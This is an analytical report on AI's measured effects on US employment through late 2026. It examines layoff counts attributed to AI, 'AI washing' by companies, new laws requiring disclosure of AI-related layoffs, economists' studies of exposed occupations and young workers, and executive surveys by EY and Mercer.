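|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | about 470,000 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | about 150,000 | 8,688 | about 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts was about four times as high in 2026 as in 2025, partly because other cuts fell, especially in government, where announced cuts dropped by 92 percent. If employers had announced as many cuts overall as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12 percent, still more than double the 2025 share.

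Employers attributed an average of about 16,100 job cuts a month to AI from January to July, but only about 2,900 a month from August to October. That is a fall of more than 80 percent, while cuts for all other reasons fell by only about a tenth. The drop came just as Axios was describing executives' more careful language. The count can't show whether fewer cuts were actually due to AI or employers gave other reasons for them.

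The number of job cuts attributed to AI is also very uneven from month to month. In October 2025, employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI, almost two-thirds of the year's total up to then, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon's 14,000 cuts would make up nearly half of that month's figure if Challenger classified them all under AI, even though Jassy said within days that AI wasn't the cause.

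A single company, Procter & Gamble, may also explain much of the rise in November 2026. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger appears to have counted most of the company's plan at once, although the company has until 2030 to carry it out. If so, Procter & Gamble could account for most of the month's AI-attributed cuts. Andy Challenger said AI was "back in a big way" after three quiet months, but a single large announcement can cause such a rise.

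The count can therefore rise while many executives soften their language. The count adds up job cuts, so Procter & Gamble's one plan can outweigh the denials of Etsy and Microsoft, which together covered about 5,000 cuts. It also doesn't measure tone, so a company that says it is "reorganizing around AI" can add as many cuts to the total as one that boasts of replacing people.

### AI washing

In the context of layoffs, AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that a company made for other reasons. The clearest recent accusation came from Australia. In November 2026, the airline Qantas said it would cut 850 jobs and send some corporate work offshore as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. The workers' union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts." *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026)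 reports that Qantas said it was looking for redeployment opportunities but did not respond to the accusation.

The union had an obvious reason to object, so its accusation isn't strong evidence. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, made a better argument. He pointed out that Accenture would first move the work, mainly to India, and automate it later, and he asked why other employees needed to take over jobs that AI was supposedly making redundant. Qantas could reply that a contractor has to standardize the work before software can do it. That may be true, but other people will still be doing the Australian employees' work when they leave, and automation would explain only what happens later to the jobs in India.

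Gal also said that a company may face criticism for cutting jobs to save money but can look innovative if it presents the same decision as part of an AI transformation. The executives at Etsy and Microsoft evidently judged the risks differently.

Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any workforce reduction. She also said that "AI costs a lot of money" and that layoffs can offset the cost. If a company spends $200 million more on computing for AI and offsets it by cutting 1,000 employees who cost $200,000 each, the AI spending led to the cuts, but AI may not be doing any of those employees' work.

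To prove AI washing, a critic would have to show that the company would have made the same cuts without AI. Outsiders can rarely do that, but they can check where the work went. AI was probably a pretext if the company soon hires people elsewhere to do it. The company's claim is much more believable if it serves as many customers as before with fewer people and its records show AI doing the work they used to do. By this test, the Qantas announcement looks weak, while Benioff's claim about support staff could be checked against Salesforce's records of customer requests.

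### When companies hide AI's part

Companies can also cut jobs because of AI and give another reason. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, which excerpts a report by WIRED, notes that companies had celebrated handing customer service, sales and accounting tasks to AI, but risked their reputations if they admitted dismissing people as a result. It also says companies can take decades to reorganize around a new technology, which makes it hard for economists to link a particular layoff to that technology. After that long, even managers may not know how much AI contributed.

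TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) describes a dispute in which the New York State Nurses Association said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of an AI-powered system. A union fighting layoffs gains public sympathy by blaming AI, so its account needs checking too. But the union named a cause that an employer might prefer to leave out.

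Companies can also reduce staff without announcing any layoffs. Axios reported in October 2025 that JPMorgan and Walmart had revealed plans to slow hiring, citing AI. If a bank loses 500 people a year to retirement and resignation and replaces only 200, it will have 300 fewer jobs but no layoffs for Challenger to count. The people most affected may be graduates the bank would otherwise have hired.

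AI washing makes the count too high and concealment makes it too low, but nobody knows which error is larger, so there's no reason to assume they cancel out. The balance can also change from month to month as executives decide whether mentioning AI will help or hurt them, and it may have changed this way between July and November.

### Asking employers by law

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers directly whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a large layoff. The question is a checkbox on the notice that companies must file before such layoffs under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Employers that check the box must also name the technology, according to National Law Review. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none checked the box.

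None of the 160 companies checked the box, which is good evidence that either AI-related layoffs were uncommon among them or some didn't report them, but it doesn't show which. If AI had contributed to layoffs at one company in 100, and every company answered honestly, there would still be a 20 percent chance of this result. If it had contributed at one in 20, the chance would be less than one in 3,000.

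The rule also doesn't cover small layoffs. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) says the rule applies to companies with at least 50 employees when they lay off at least 25 workers, or a third of the workforce, at one site. Montefiore could have laid off its 12 nurses without filing a notice, whatever the cause.

Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney, offered another explanation in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). He said that until employers have clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Other lawmakers have proposed or passed broader rules.

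| Rule | What employers have to report | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Whether a layoff in a WARN notice is connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California, SB 951 | When AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination | The governor signed it on 30 September 2026; it takes effect in July 2027 |
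| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Annual reports on how AI affects the workforce and business practices, from businesses with more than 50 employees | Both houses passed it in June 2026; it was awaiting the governor's decision on 4 September |
| Federal, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports on layoffs due to AI, positions left unfilled, hiring and retraining | In a Senate committee since November 2025; House members introduced a version in June 2026 |

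Giella describes the Connecticut and California laws. California will also publish a quarterly statewide summary and study AI's effects on hiring and the workplace. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change which employers must give notice, the 60-day notice period or the penalties.

New York's newer bill would cover companies that aren't laying anyone off (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its sponsors held an event in Rochester in August to press Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026), and they were still pressing her in early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

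The federal bill would come closest to filling the gaps in Challenger's count. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want the Department of Labor to compile the companies' answers into a public report (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Companies would have to report positions they left unfilled because of AI (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*), which could reveal the bank's 300 missing jobs in the earlier example. The Senate version (U.S. Congress, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025) went to committee the day its sponsors introduced it.

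Amodei's warnings may have helped advance the bill. In arguing for it, Hawley said experts expected AI to drive unemployment as high as 10 to 20 percent within five years, the same range Amodei had given in May 2025.

All these rules have to define when AI is responsible for a layoff. New York asks whether automation *contributed*, and California's law applies when AI *caused* the layoff. The Senate bill would count employees laid off *largely* because of AI, according to CIO Dive. In the earlier example, where AI lets eight people do the work of ten, it clearly contributed to the two departures. A company could still argue that falling sales were the larger reason, because it would have kept all ten people if it had more orders. It might then have to check New York's box but have nothing to report under the Senate bill.

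GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six federal bills on AI and work introduced in the year to mid-March 2026 and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. One improvement would be to ask companies for facts that require less judgment, such as which tasks the departing employees did, who or what does them now, and whether the company is hiring for similar work elsewhere. Companies could still give misleading answers, but auditors would have specific claims to check.

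### How well the June claim fits employers

Gizmodo's headline described employers poorly when it appeared in mid-June. Employers were telling their own workers that AI was a reason for layoffs, even as AI sellers reassured workers at other companies. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reported that month that companies had just cited AI more often than any other reason for job cuts for the third month in a row. AI remained the most cited reason through July.

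The headline was more accurate from August to October, when some well-known technology companies were denying that AI was replacing workers and Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI had fallen almost to zero. Technology companies still led the year's layoffs in November, but by then Procter & Gamble and Allstate were also mentioning AI, and insurers announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record.

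The change among employers was therefore only partial, and it came later than among AI sellers. Companies that sell technology or hire many software engineers have particular reasons to avoid sounding eager to replace people. A consumer goods company explaining a cost-cutting plan to shareholders may have less to lose by mentioning AI. After Procter & Gamble's announcement, other manufacturers may find it easier to do the same.

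## What AI had done to employment by late 2026

Layoff announcements give only the reasons employers choose to state, so economists measure AI's effect on jobs by comparing employment in occupations where AI can do a lot with employment in those where it can do little. By late 2026, none of the main American studies had found large job losses across the economy. Altman said he was delighted to have been wrong about entry-level office jobs, but payroll records showed employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations falling further behind that of other people their age.

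### How economists look for displacement

Economists start with an AI exposure score for each occupation, based either on what AI could do in theory or on records of what people ask AI systems to do. They rank the occupations by score and split them into groups, often fifths. Then they compare how employment or unemployment changed in each group between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and some later date.

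The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Late 2022 | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in high-exposure occupations | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |
| Workers in low-exposure occupations | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
| All workers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |

The gap between the two groups is 10 percentage points. If the high-exposure occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have 1,050 workers. They have 100 fewer than that, a shortfall of 9.5 percent.

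The total number of jobs hasn't changed, so the gap of 100 doesn't show that AI eliminated 100 jobs. The table would look the same if 50 people who would have become junior analysts had become electricians instead, and nobody would be out of work. The gap counts each of them twice, as a missing analyst and as an extra electrician.

Something other than AI could also have caused the gap. If employment in the high-exposure occupations grew from 900 in 2019 to 1,000 during the pandemic, the fall to 950 may just be the end of a hiring boom. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and remote work changed how companies hire for office jobs. The comparison can also miss job losses caused by AI. If AI reduced employment by 5 percent in both groups, the gap would be zero.

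Different measures of how exposed jobs are to AI give different results. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites a comparison of seven measures in which computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. It also cites Anthropic's research on computer and mathematical work, where AI could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks but people were using Claude meaningfully for only 33 percent. A study based on what AI could do may therefore be looking for job losses where hardly anybody uses it yet.

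### The labor market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has published the best-known running check. Its first report, written with the Brookings Institution in 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and asked whether the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, was shifting away from jobs that AI could automate. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the result as broad stability. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed about the same, and unemployed people weren't increasingly coming from exposed occupations, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*

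The lab reached much the same conclusion in its update of 14 October 2026, after another year of better models. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and still no clear link between AI's arrival and changes in the mix of occupations.

Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured exposure differently, by how many of a job's tasks people use Claude to automate. In July, he drew together 18 months of the company's economic research and, using recent Bureau of Labor Statistics data, found that unemployment had not risen faster among more exposed workers than among less exposed ones, Lichtenberg reports. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June, and there was roughly one job opening for each unemployed person.

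McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged." Every occupation on the government's list includes tasks Claude can't handle, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. Like Suleyman's distinction between tasks and jobs, this leaves open how many people each occupation will need. McCrory also doesn't expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment by July 2027. He works for a company that sells AI, but his finding fits poorly with Amodei's warnings, so he had no obvious reason to slant it this way.

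SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found a similar pattern with another exposure score. The whole labor market had weakened slightly since 2022, and exposed workers had done no worse than others. The unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

These findings agree even though the studies measure exposure differently, so a poorly chosen measure is unlikely to be hiding severe harm to employment. But American figures for unemployment by occupation come from one monthly survey of households, the Current Population Survey, so the studies share its limitations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the survey's sample is too small to divide narrow age groups by exposure. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who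 has never had a job doesn't count toward the unemployment rate of the occupation she is trying to enter.

Goldman Sachs did find a small loss. Its economist Elsie Peng estimated that over the previous year AI removed about 25,000 jobs a month by substituting for workers and added about 9,000 by augmenting them, a net loss of 16,000 a month (Fortune, 2026). She combined a score for how easily AI could displace an occupation's workers with an index by International Monetary Fund economists of how well AI complements them. Telephone operators and insurance claims clerks ranked high for substitution, while judges and construction managers ranked high for augmentation.

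That comes to 192,000 jobs in a year, or about 0.1 percent of the American labor force. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) puts the effect on the unemployment rate at 0.1 percentage points. Peng thinks the true loss was probably smaller, because her method doesn't fully count people hired to build data centers or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. Puresource News says Goldman lowered its estimate in June to about 11,000 jobs a month, the figure Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported.

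A change of 0.1 points is too small to distinguish from normal changes in the unemployment rate, so Goldman's estimate doesn't contradict Yale's finding of no visible link. The estimated effect is larger relative to job growth. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026. If AI removed 16,000 a month throughout the year, employers would have added 87,000 a month without it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

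The strongest evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update of a 2025 Stanford study, uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, enough to study workers aged 22 to 25 separately.

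Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. That is a shortfall of 19 percent. By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened. (Earlier versions of the study gave 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a different calculation that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Comparing 13 percent with 19 percent would exaggerate the change.)

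Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young people quit or lost exposed jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. This fits with what JPMorgan and Walmart said about slowing their hiring.

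The effect on employment also depended on how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work on tasks with its help. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Suleyman and Huang rely on a similar distinction between automation and augmentation. The findings suggest that this distinction is real but that both kinds of use are already common.

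### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the decline. They tested several other explanations. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly, so a slump in hiring programmers doesn't fully explain the decline. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates narrowed the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8.

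The pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. By mid-2020, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points, which erased that gain and left them about 17 points below their 2018 and 2019 level relative to the least exposed. They kept losing ground for more than three years after the boom had worn off.

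Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrank to 9, and in a second sample it shrank from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so it is hard to separate AI's effect from a broader problem with jobs for graduates. Pandemic schooling, for instance, might have left recent graduates less prepared. But AI may also be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes some of AI's effect. AI could therefore account for anywhere from close to zero to about 18 points of the gap.

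The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The national figures stop in 2024, so they can't show whether the gap later grew, but they are a good reason not to treat 19 percent as the loss for all young Americans.

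*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau study published in September, measures AI exposure by college major. It scores each major by the occupations its graduates usually entered before AI spread, so an accounting graduate who ends up working in a restaurant still counts as an accounting graduate. A study that sorts people by their current job would count her as a restaurant worker and make employment in the low-exposure group look stronger. According to the bureau's summary, initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

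This suggests that many of the young people missing from jobs exposed to AI did find work, but at lower pay. Lower pay would matter to a student choosing a major even if the unemployment rate didn't change.

Other evidence on graduates is more encouraging. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), an October review of research, cites a spring survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which companies planned to hire 5.6 percent more graduates from the class of 2026, up from the 2.4 percent decrease they had planned in the fall. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI exposure doesn't appear to explain young graduates' difficulties. It notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and was higher in 2017.

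Since 2022, though, graduates aged 22 to 27 have had a higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?* That was uncommon in the past, when a new degree usually gave people an advantage.

### Firms that spend the most on AI

Exposure scores can't show whether a particular employer uses AI. Kharazian and colleagues had better information because two of them work for Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills. They matched Ramp's records of which firms pay AI vendors with employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The matched data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

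The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They ranked adopters by spending per employee in those first months and compared the top third with the rest. To measure the effect of adoption, they compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that hadn't adopted yet but later would.

| | Never adopted | Lower spending | Highest spending |
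|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Typical headcount growth in the year before adoption* | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in headcount over two years, compared with later adopters | – | −0.6% (could be chance) | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level headcount | – | −1.7% (could be chance) | +12.0% |

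*For firms that never adopted, the year to December 2024.

Kharazian and colleagues conclude that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss." The results count against one simple prediction, that any company using a lot of AI will quickly shrink, but they don't show that AI caused the hiring.

The biggest spenders on AI were small companies that were already growing quickly, and adopters of all kinds were more than three times as likely as other firms to have venture capital. Suppose a start-up with 27 employees raises $10 million in March, buys AI coding tools in April and hires three people in June. The AI spending came before the hiring, but the new money paid for both. A similar start-up that hasn't raised its money yet will probably buy AI and hire later, so comparing the two would make AI look like the cause. In three of the 11 months tested before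 adoption, headcount at the highest-spending firms already differed from the comparison group's by more than chance would easily explain.

The size of the effect also suggests another cause. Eighteen months after adoption, the highest-spending firms were about 32 percent larger than the comparison implied they would have been without it. For a firm of 27 people, that means eight or nine extra employees, who would cost over $1 million a year at the average salary in this group. The firm initially spent about $900 a month on AI. AI might have made the firm productive enough to afford them, but new funding is a simpler explanation.

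The gain in headcount is statistically clear only among information companies, a group that includes software, internet and media firms. It also affects few workers, because the highest-spending firms had about 44,000 employees, compared with about 768,000 at the firms that spent less. About 95% of employees at firms that adopted AI therefore worked where adoption made no detectable difference to headcount.

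Even if AI caused the hiring, total employment might not have risen. A start-up that grows by taking customers from an older company adds jobs to Ramp's data, while the older company may cut jobs elsewhere. To separate AI's effect from everything else that makes firms grow, researchers would need something close to an experiment. For example, a software vendor could give free AI tools to half of its applicants by lottery and compare hiring in the two groups two years later.

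The paper nevertheless advises young people to choose employers that use AI. This may be sensible, since fast-growing companies are good places to start a career whether or not AI caused their growth.

### How unemployment can stay low while entry-level hiring falls

The unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms used to hire 1,000 graduates a year as junior analysts and now hire 800. Of the 200 graduates who would have been hired before, 120 take different jobs, 50 go to graduate school and 30 keep looking. Junior hiring has fallen by a fifth, but only 30 more people are unemployed.

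Young workers in exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of employees, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment in the exposed group removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that loss, so total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

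Employers have also been hiring and dismissing fewer people of all ages. This protects people who already have jobs but makes a first job harder to get, whether or not AI is involved.

The unemployment rate alone can be a poor guide to the job market. It fell to 4 percent in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, released on 4 December. Economists had expected employers to add about 90,000 jobs. The bureau also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

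The unemployment rate could fall because the labor force, meaning people who are working or looking for work, shrank by 178,000 in November. When an unemployed person stops looking, the rate falls even though nobody has been hired. If everyone who left the labor force had been unemployed, their departure alone would have lowered the rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

Immigration matters even more over a longer period. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, calculated that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month since September (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). With almost no net immigration, he said, most estimates suggest that this is enough to keep unemployment from rising. A few years earlier, growth that slow would have been a warning sign. So 4 percent unemployment is good evidence that there were no mass layoffs, but not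 that employers were eager to hire.

November's weak hiring isn't good evidence that AI is replacing workers, either. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes it to high interest rates and inflation. Among the industries Xinhua lists, transportation and warehousing lost the most jobs (13,000), followed by government (12,000). Financial activities, which includes many office jobs exposed to AI, lost only 5,000.

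### Where the studies disagree

Several apparent contradictions come from studies of different people.

| Study | Latest data or update | What it measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | October 2026 | Employment, unemployment and the mix of occupations in the whole workforce | Losses within one small age group |
| McCrory, Anthropic | July 2026 | Unemployment among workers in more and less exposed jobs | Graduates who have never had a job |
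| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Employment by age and exposure at ADP's clients | Jobs at new and very small firms |
| Goldman Sachs | April 2026 | Net jobs lost to substitution after gains from augmentation | Some jobs created by AI investment and growth |
| Kharazian and colleagues | February 2026 | Headcount at firms that pay for AI | Jobs lost at competitors |

Yale's and Stanford's findings can both be right, because a serious problem for a few percent of workers doesn't show up in an average of all workers. Stanford's paper lists the lack of economy-wide job losses as its first finding. Ramp's results are also compatible with Stanford's, because fast-growing firms with 27 employees can hire juniors while large firms hire fewer, and because Kharazian and colleagues define "entry-level" by seniority in any occupation rather than by age in occupations exposed to AI.

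Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that firms may also change their hiring plans because of what they expect AI to do. A bank that leaves junior positions empty while it waits for better software would count as a non-adopter, and its reduced hiring would make adopters look better by comparison.

Researchers disagree about whether there was any unusual fall in junior hiring after ChatGPT's release. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) cites studies that find a decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Sweden, and others that find no distinct fall in junior hiring. It calls both the size and the cause of the effect unresolved.

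Studies also disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that much of the link disappears once they account for working from home. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained. They suspect the results differ because the data do, so more statistical adjustments are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

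The timing is also disputed. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings declined more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT could have caused it. That is the strongest point against blaming AI for the early decline, but it applies much less to the continued decline in 2025 and 2026.

Studies also disagree about pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found no effect on employment in occupations where people use Claude heavily, but 6.7 percent lower growth in real wages after 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found fewer young workers and little difference in pay. Their pay figures cover only base salary and would miss cuts in bonuses or overtime. But the Apollo paper finds the largest losses among low-paid service workers and none among top earners,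 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly threatens well-paid office work.

### What the data rule out

By mid-2026, AI hadn't caused anything like the 10 to 20 percent unemployment that Amodei said was possible within five years. About 6.9 million Americans, or 4 percent of the labor force, were unemployed in November. A 10 percent rate would mean about 17 million, a difference researchers couldn't miss. AI also hadn't eliminated half of entry-level office jobs. Even in the ADP sample, which shows a larger decline than national surveys, young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen by 11 percent.

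Altman was right in May that AI had eliminated fewer of these jobs than he had expected. But young people in exposed occupations show the clearest signs of harm, and the first version of the Stanford study had been public for nine months when he spoke. An executive can fairly say that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, but there is much less support for the claim that it hasn't hurt new graduates' prospects.

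The data don't rule out larger losses later. The ADP records end in June 2026 and Ramp's in February, so neither covers the period after companies released new models in the autumn. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* reports a forecast by another Goldman economist, Joseph Briggs, that AI could displace about 15 million workers over ten years. That averages 125,000 a month, five times Peng's estimate of the jobs lost to substitution in April. Briggs also expects AI to create jobs, and the economy already creates 25 to 35 million each year, so even this forecast doesn't imply permanent mass unemployment.

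Amodei's case would become much stronger if the gap spread to older workers. Employment among people aged 26 to 30 grew 5 to 7 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, depending on the sample, which hints that the gap is already spreading. But only the larger figure is statistically clear, and it almost vanishes after adjusting for education. A rise in dismissals, or a rise in unemployment confined to exposed occupations, would be more worrying than a further fall in hiring. More dismissals would mean that companies were replacing people who already knew the job.

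The optimists would have better evidence if the gap for young workers stopped growing while companies used more AI. Their case would be stronger still if people who graduated in 2024 and 2025 caught up by age 30, since that would mean AI had delayed their careers without ending them. The best evidence of the three would be an experiment in which firms randomly assigned to receive AI hired more juniors than firms that weren't.

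## What executives say in surveys, filings and to their own staff

If executives changed only their public message in spring 2026, they should have stayed as gloomy as before where the public wasn't listening. A real change of mind should have softened their private expectations too, probably before it softened their speeches.

Executives come closer to stating their private opinions in anonymous surveys, stock-offering documents and messages to their own staff than they do on a conference stage. Nobody can praise or blame them for an anonymous answer. A company that misleads investors in an offering document risks lawsuits. Executives who address their staff have to explain decisions that will soon affect those people. But survey results can depend on a few words in the question, lawyers write offering documents to cover every possible danger, and a boss who needs cooperation has reasons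 to reassure people.

### EY's falling figure

The survey result that best supports a change of mind among CEOs comes from EY-Parthenon, EY's strategy consulting arm, but EY's own publications don't support the way 凤凰网科技 describes it. In its summary of the Wall Street Journal's July story, 凤凰网科技 reports that the share of CEOs who expected AI investment to cause large layoffs fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026.

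EY's January press release, *CEOs double down on AI, transformation and M&A to drive growth* (2026), reports that the share of CEOs who expected AI investment to reduce headcount by any amount fell from 46 percent in January 2025 to 24 percent in December 2025. EY's May release, *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026), gives the 20 percent figure and compares it with the same 46 percent, but describes that 46 percent as the share expecting a reduction in *hiring*.

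Reducing hiring and laying people off are different plans. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees loses 100 people a year and hires 120. If AI leads it to hire only 105, it still grows by five. Another company could keep hiring at its old rate and lay off 50 people.

For its May 2026 report, *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?*, EY asked CEOs how they expected AI to change their workforce strategy over the next three years. Forty-four percent chose redesigning roles to combine people and AI, 42 percent chose large-scale retraining, and 20 percent chose "Reducing hiring in certain roles." CEOs could choose at most two answers, so the share planning to hire less was probably above 20 percent. None of the answers mentioned layoffs, so CEOs who planned them had no accurate option.

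The starting figure is hard to check because EY's report on the January 2025 survey, *How can a strategic transformation mindset unlock long-term value?* (2025), doesn't include the question. EY's *CEOs undeterred by uncertain business landscape as confidence in growth outlook rises* (2025) has the nearest result, but it isn't about AI: 42 percent of CEOs thought declining profitability could lead to workforce reductions.

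The drop from 24 to 20 percent means very little, because EY seems to have changed the question. The earlier drop from 46 to 24 percent is more useful, since EY uses the word "headcount" for both dates. If that drop is real, CEOs became much less likely during 2025 to expect AI-related cuts, before the spring polls, the booing at graduation ceremonies and Altman's appearance in Sydney. That timing fits a real change in their expectations better than a change in what they chose to say publicly. But EY surveyed the heads of large companies in industries from consumer goods to energy, so its figures are about employers in general and can't show what Altman, Suleyman or Huang believed.

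EY also drew a stronger conclusion than its data support. Andrea Guerzoni, a senior executive at EY, which sells advice on closing skills gaps, said in the May release that "CEOs do not currently see AI as a substitute for human labor" and that the real risk was a growing skills gap.

### Mercer's 99 percent

Mercer, another consulting firm, seems to have found the opposite. NDTV reports that 99 percent of executives in Mercer's survey expected AI to cause at least some job losses within two years. The survey included 825 C-suite leaders (chief executives, finance chiefs and other top executives) and 1,650 heads of human resources. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) changed the C-suite leaders to CEOs and the job losses to layoffs.

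The original, Mercer's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), refers to "at least some headcount reduction," which a company can achieve by not replacing people who retire. Mercer collected the answers in September and October 2025, so the two-year period ends in the autumn of 2027. The answers were about eight months old when the figure made headlines in June 2026, the same month as Gizmodo's article, so they can't show that executives stayed pessimistic in private after becoming optimistic in public.

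The phrase "at least some" also sets a very low bar, especially for big companies. Suppose AI eliminates one job in 1,000 over two years, and the losses fall at random. A company with 50 employees has about a 5 percent chance of losing at least one job, while a company with 5,000 has a more than 99 percent chance. Nearly every executive at companies of that larger size could honestly expect some reduction, even with so few jobs lost overall.

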